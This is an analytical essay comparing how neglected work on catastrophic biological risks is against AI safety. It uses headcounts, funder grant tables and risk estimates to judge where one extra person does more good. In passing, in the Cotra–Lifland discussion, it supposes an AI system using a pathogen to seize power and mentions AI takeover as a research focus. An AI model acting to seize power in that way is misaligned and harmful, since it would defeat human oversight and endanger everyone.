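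Others work openly, but for employers with a much broader purpose. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center Announces Fellows Accepted to 2026 ELBI Class* lists members of a biosecurity fellowship and their employers, which include the State Department, the US agency that stockpiles medical countermeasures, a federal laboratory for animal diseases, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a defence contractor. These fellows may not work on GCBRs full time, but someone who counted only staff at dedicated non-profits would miss any who do.

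Academics are also hard to classify, because they may split their time between biosecurity and other research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, was due to move from Harvard to Stanford in January 2026 for a post focused on biosecurity, while continuing scientific research through other appointments there. A count of people working full-time on biosecurity could include or exclude him, depending on how it defines "full-time job", and an FTE count would require knowing how he divides his hours.

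People who work on both AI and biology can appear in two headcounts. SecureBio's AI team writes tests of how much AI models know about biology, and OpenAI has advertised for a lead researcher on chemical and biological risk. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* invites people to spend eight weeks full time on biological risks that advanced AI makes worse. An estimator could reasonably count any of these people under biosecurity or AI safety. Counting them under both is fine for describing each field, but the two totals then can't be added together, and the double counting makes the fields look more separate than they are.

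By far the largest group is public health workers whose work helps against GCBRs without being aimed at them. Even a very low weight for them can change the answer. If 10,000 such people each did 1% as much against GCBRs as someone working on them full time, they would add 100 FTEs, nearly two-thirds of Bakerlee's total of 160. The 1% is invented, and any real estimate would also have to invent a weight, because no published headcount makes this adjustment. Bakerlee's total corresponds to the explicitly targeted money, so comparing it with Lewis's $1 billion of quality-adjusted spending would be a mistake.

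### Whether people are scarcer than money

Bakerlee and Snyder-Beattie both say that the field lacks people more than money, especially people who can take charge of a project and finish it. Bakerlee thinks a lack of technical credentials rarely holds a project back, and wants someone to headhunt leaders for a list of unfilled projects. About half of Snyder-Beattie's team have no biology background. Their colleague Ajeya (2025), in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, suggested that a number of generalists working on AI should probably move to biosecurity, though she said that biology was not her field and that she relied partly on others for the size of the risk.

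All three work for the same funder. A grantmaker with money to spend will naturally notice a shortage of people to fund, while a small organisation whose application was just rejected might describe the problem differently. None of the three gives figures for how long posts stay vacant or how many good applicants are turned away. The best evidence is that Snyder-Beattie was willing to pay for full-time work on glycol vapours and improvised air filters but had nobody doing either, and that the protective equipment project had only an interim chief executive.

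Some evidence from outside this circle also suggests that people are scarce. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reported a "near absence of human capital" working between government and industry on biosecurity. But its workshop was about national defence and public-private partnerships, and it also listed securing adequate flows of capital as a difficulty, so it doesn't show that money is plentiful.

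The shortage also seems to be uneven. Lewis saw few openings for direct work in 2020, and Pivotal's organisers worry that large future cohorts may not have enough mentors. A field can have more beginners than it can supervise and still be unable to find anyone to run a new organisation. The value of one more person therefore depends heavily on who it is, which a headcount can't show.

Several programmes have tried to bring more people into the field. Pivotal, for example, scheduled a nine-week fellowship from August to October 2026, with stipends of £6,000 to £8,000. Twenty fellows working for nine weeks amount to about 3.5 FTEs over a year. That would add about 12% to a workforce of 30 people working on these defences, although headcount would rise by two-thirds during those nine weeks. Extensions of up to two months would add a little more.

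The lasting effect depends on how many fellows stay. If a quarter of them took full-time jobs in the field, Bakerlee's count would rise by five, or 3%. Other schemes look for more experienced people. *Fellowship, Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp (2026)* describes a course that the Council on Strategic Risks offered for mid-career professionals, and *Announcing the Oxford Biosecurity Group Talent Database* (Lin BL, 2026) invited people who want to lead projects or start organisations to register. Coefficient Giving also pays people to change careers. Snyder-Beattie says that some of the field's top people came in this way, but gives no number. Without figures for how many people stay and leave, nobody can say how far these programmes have raised the total above 160.

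## How to compare the figures with those for AI safety

Someone choosing between biology and AI needs to compare these 160 people and their funding with the people and funding in AI safety, the technical and policy work to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. AI safety has grown so fast that the date of a figure can matter as much as how it was estimated.

### How many people work on AI safety

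For several years, the usual estimate of how many people work on AI safety came from 80,000 Hours. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, put the number at about 400 FTEs, with a 90% chance that it was between 200 and 1,000. Hilton took the geometric mean of three estimates, the first based on a public database of organisations, the second on earlier work by Gavin Leech that allowed for academics, and the third on a list by Stephen McAleese. For technical research, the estimates were 196, 580 and 267 FTEs, with a mean of about 310. For governance and strategy, they were 151, 100 and 81, with a mean of about 107. Hilton excluded people still training for the work and those who contributed only indirectly. The previous figure was 300, and Hilton attributed the increase to a better estimate rather than to new recruits.

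In September 2025 McAleese published a new count of about 1,100 FTEs, with 600 on technical work and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find 70 technical organisations and 45 others, then estimated from their websites how many staff worked on AI safety. The count has errors in both directions. Apart Research, for example, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 FTEs listed for the centre were relevant to the risks in question. But an academic in technical safety pointed out that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, and expected the people missing from the list to outnumber those wrongly on it. McAleese agreed that many contributors were missing.

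80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* also treats 1,100 as a probable undercount. It estimates that "a few thousand" people work on major risks from AI, though not all of them work on systems that might seek power. The article came out in 2025 (Qureshi, 2025, *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*), but this passage must date from September 2025 or later because it cites the count of 1,100.

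Nobody seems to have repeated McAleese's count for 2026. Technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year in his data, which would take them from 620 (the unrounded figure) to about 750. Growth may well have been faster. An April 2026 estimate was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year, while Pivotal's biodefence fellowship had about 20 places. It isn't clear how many of the AI safety fellows will stay in the field. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full time in AI safety, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). But MATS is a prestigious programme and may place more of its alumni than most fellowships do.

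The companies' own safety teams are hard to count from outside. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that everyone at the companies who focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people at most, but still well above the about 90 technical staff McAleese listed at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta.

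### How much money AI safety receives

The best current figures come from the largest funder of both fields. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, written after August 2026, gives three years of grant commitments:

| Year | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity | AI money per biosecurity dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | $5.60 |
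| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | $5.40 |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected for the year) | over $150 million (so far) | about $6.70 |

Biosecurity grants have already passed the $100 million that the funder expected for 2026. If the three smaller funders in the 2024 study still give what they gave then, explicitly targeted philanthropy for GCBRs comes to about $163 million, up from the $113 million we would get using the funder's expected total. AI giving has grown even faster. In August alone the funder committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025, although its chief executive had warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

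These figures are commitments, and some cover several years. The 2026 total includes $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research. Spending in 2026 will therefore be lower than the total in the table.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder of work on catastrophic risks, leans further towards AI. Of the roughly $34 million it allocated in 2025, about 86% went to AI and 7.5% to biology, or more than $11 for AI per dollar for biology. Someone outside the fund estimated these shares by sorting its 89 grantees based on their websites. If a grantee worked in two areas, half of its grant was counted towards each. Counting those grants in full would raise the biology figure to $2.9 million, which is still only 8% of the total.

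Philanthropy provides only part of the money for AI safety, because AI companies pay for their own safety teams. A 2023 estimate, now far out of date, valued the safety work of four companies at $32 million a year. It multiplied guessed team sizes by salaries and doubled the result to cover overheads.

### Why the ranking depends on the count

In 2020 Lewis compared about $3 billion of planned US biosecurity spending with tens of millions of dollars for AI safety, and observed that most problems are less neglected than AI safety. In the same report, Lewis calls GCBRs relatively more neglected, at least among people mainly concerned with the long-term future. The two claims are consistent because the $3 billion covers biosecurity of every kind, while the second claim concerns only the few people who prioritize GCBRs.

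80,000 Hours still considers AI safety the more neglected field, though less neglected than it was before interest grew rapidly in 2023. This again compares the whole field of biosecurity with work aimed specifically at AI risk. An equivalent count for AI safety would have to include companies' ordinary work to make their systems secure and reliable, which nobody has totalled.

Bakerlee's comparison points the other way. It sets 160 people in biology against more than 200 *organisations* in AI safety, a number Bakerlee got from the AI model Claude and checked with a colleague. The organisations in McAleese's count average just under ten people each. At that size, 200 of them would employ about 1,900 people, 12 times Bakerlee's total for biology, although newer organisations are probably smaller. Comparing the number of organisations in each field would also be misleading. The Biosecurity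 World map shows 120, which would make the fields look similar in size, but most of those do little or nothing specific to GCBRs.

| What is compared | Biology | AI safety | More neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field against targeted work, 2020 | about $3 billion (US only) | tens of millions | AI safety |
| Lewis's adjusted total against targeted work, 2026 | about $1 billion (2020 guess) | over $1 billion, from one funder | roughly equal |
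| Targeted grants by Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $65 million | $351 million | biology |
| Targeted staff | 160 | 1,100 | biology |

In the second row, Lewis's adjusted total for biology in 2020 was at least ten times what AI safety received. One funder now expects to commit as much to AI safety in a year as that biology total. The adjusted total for biology may have grown too, perhaps to $1.6 billion if it kept pace with the US budget, but most of the gap has closed, even without counting indirect work on AI safety.

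### A worked comparison

One more person adds 0.63% to a field of 160 but only 0.09% to a field of 1,100. In proportion, the recruit to biology makes about seven times as much difference. Whether that recruit does more good also depends on how large each risk is. If the fields are equally tractable, one more person is worth the same in both when

AI risk ÷ AI safety staff = biological risk ÷ biology staff

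Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that the chance of a biological catastrophe killing everyone within our lifetimes is 1% to 3%. The table gives the level of AI risk at which an extra person would do as much good in AI safety as in reducing biological risks. If the AI risk is higher than that, the extra person does more good in AI safety.

| AI safety staff | If biological risk is 1% | If biological risk is 3% |
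|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 6.9% | 20.6% |
| 3,000 | 18.8% | 56.3% |

Many serious estimates of AI risk fall inside these ranges, so uncertainty about the AI safety headcount alone can change which field someone should prefer. Someone who puts biological risk at 2% and AI risk at 25% should prefer AI safety by a factor of about 1.8 if 1,100 people work on AI safety, but biological risk by a factor of 1.5 if 3,000 do.

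The thresholds in the table assume that the two problems are equally tractable, which is a large assumption. 80,000 Hours thinks biological risk is more tractable, because several measures would very probably reduce it and experts disagree less about what to do than they do in AI safety. If doubling the biology workforce removed twice as large a share of its risk as doubling the AI workforce did, every threshold would double.

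The headcounts may not be comparable either. Bakerlee's 160 apparently includes support staff. Hilton left supporting roles out of the 400 and guessed that there were another 800, so including them, as Bakerlee apparently did, might have tripled the count. It is unclear how many support staff are in McAleese's 1,100. McAleese also counted part of the staff at broader institutions, whereas Bakerlee left out anyone for whom biosecurity was only part of the job.

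The two risk estimates should also cover the same period and the same kind of outcome. Estimates of AI risk often run to 2070 or 2100 and include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. Estimates of biological risk usually cover only extinction. Lewis thinks most of the danger from GCBRs lies in disasters short of extinction, so comparing extinction risks alone understates biological risk relative to AI risk, unless humanity would reliably recover from those lesser disasters.

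The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes closest to a fair comparison because it asked about extinction by 2100 from both causes. AI experts gave AI a 3% chance of causing it, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave it 0.38%. For biology, the groups' medians ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100, and the forecasters' tended to be lower. If the low end is the forecasters' figure and the high end is the experts', we can divide each risk by the number of staff working on it, 160 for biology and 1,100 for AI safety. The risk per staff member is then 2.3 times as high for biology on the experts' estimates, but nearly 28 times as high for AI on the forecasters'. The experts on each risk already worked on it, so they were not neutral, and there is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately over decades.

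### What the two risk figures include

In October 2025, Ajeya Cotra made the case for working on biology, using risks of about 20% to 30% for AI and 1% to 3% for biology. She thought AI was much more important overall, but that biology was more neglected and had more straightforward work left to do. Snyder-Beattie makes a similar argument and says that AI is at most ten times as important as biology. His own figures allow a larger gap, since a 30% AI risk is ten times a 3% biological risk but thirty times a 1% one.

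Eli Lifland, a forecaster, asked Cotra whether the biological figure included catastrophes that AI helps to cause. Cotra was relying on Snyder-Beattie for the number. She guessed that it included people using AI to design or release a pathogen, but not an AI system using a pathogen to seize power. Masks and air filters would also help if an AI system did this, so she thought the comparison slightly overstated the importance of AI work relative to biology.

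Lifland also objected that the chance of catastrophe leaves out much of what is at stake with AI, such as how good the future would be if humanity survives, or whether a small group uses AI to take power. Cotra accepted that people who care about those questions, and are suited to them, have a stronger reason to stay in AI. But she thinks most generalists in AI safety work on AI takeover or ordinary misuse, which can fairly be compared with biological risk. Her reply is persuasive as it applies to those generalists, but it doesn't settle which field matters more overall.

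A comparison has to count staff in the same field as the risk they work on. Suppose 40 of Bakerlee's 160 people work on stopping AI from helping attackers. Moving them to the AI side leaves 120 in biology and 1,140 in AI safety, so the ratio of staff rises from 6.9 to 9.5 and biology looks more neglected. But if AI-assisted attacks make up most of the 1% to 3%, the move also takes more than half of the risk out of biology and only a quarter of the staff, so biology looks less neglected relative to its risk. Todd (2024), in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, had the impression that even people in biological risk were concentrating on its overlap with AI, and that AI and its consequences took up more than 60% of effective altruism's resources for catastrophic risks. Counting the overlap under biology seems the better choice when using Snyder-Beattie's figure, since that figure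 probably includes it.

Advice to switch to biology would also stop applying once a fairly small number of people had followed it. *AIxBio looks pretty bad and it would be great to see more* recommends biology only for the next three to five entrepreneurial people who are undecided, partly because AI safety has more need of specialised skills such as machine learning and diplomacy. If the risk is 2% for biology and 25% for AI, and 3,000 people work in AI safety, biology's advantage would disappear after about 74 of them had moved across.

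### Whether the biological risk is large enough

A small workforce is a sign of neglect only if the problem deserves a larger one. The philosopher David Thorstad, who commented on Cotra's post, sees little evidence that biological risks threaten human existence.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at 1 in 30. His evidence includes laboratory escapes, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of cheap biotechnology. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, accepts many of these facts but finds no argument that leads from them to the end of civilisation. A US government study of risky influenza research, for instance, modelled at most 80 million deaths. One weapons expert judged that after 20 years the Soviet programme had no biological weapon that would change the outcome of a battle.

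If Thorstad is right, the worked comparison changes greatly. The highest of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's rough 2017 models gives a 0.014% chance of extinction per century. At that level, and with 1,100 people in AI safety, an AI risk of 0.1% would make AI the better choice. But Thorstad's series also disputes a prominent estimate of AI risk, and a sceptic who lowered both figures by the same factor would not change the ranking. Both fields would then have a weaker case relative to other causes, such as global health.

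One reader replied that what amateur biologists could do in 2023 is weak evidence of what they could do in 2085. Snyder-Beattie answered Thorstad by pointing to mirror bacteria. He puts the chance that their release would be catastrophic at more than 10%, though probably not above 80%. Thorstad had complained that people rarely gave him a specific mechanism, and this is one, but the estimate doesn't cover how likely anyone is to make and release such bacteria. The dispute is harder to resolve because the people who are most worried often withhold the details that might persuade a sceptic. Thorstad seems right that the published argument doesn't support a figure as precise as Ord's 1 in 30, but that argument also gives no good reason to think the risk is negligible.

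### Whether a large funder needs these totals

Neglectedness is a proxy for how much good the next dollar would do, which is harder to observe. A funder with years of grants in both fields could try to estimate that directly by looking at what its weakest recent grants achieved, then move money towards the field whose weakest grants did more. Coefficient Giving has traditionally worked in roughly this way, aiming for equal returns on the last dollar within causes and sometimes across them. If it succeeded, a donor would have no reason to prefer biology just because AI safety gets six times as much of Coefficient Giving's money.

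Measuring the returns to grants directly is also difficult. A grantmaker can check whether a group built a pathogen detector, but not how much the detector lowered the chance of extinction, so the returns it tries to equalise depend on the same contested risk estimates. The chief executive also says that many of the best grants became possible only after staff had recruited a founder or helped to create an organisation, and that these grants were far better than the typical last grant. A count showing that nobody was working on an important project might have revealed those opportunities, but a record of past applications would not have.

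For an individual donor, the choice of grant may matter more than the choice of field. Todd thinks that grants often differ more than tenfold in cost-effectiveness. The difference due to field size is smaller, since one more person increases a field of 160 people by about seven times as large a percentage as a field of 1,100.
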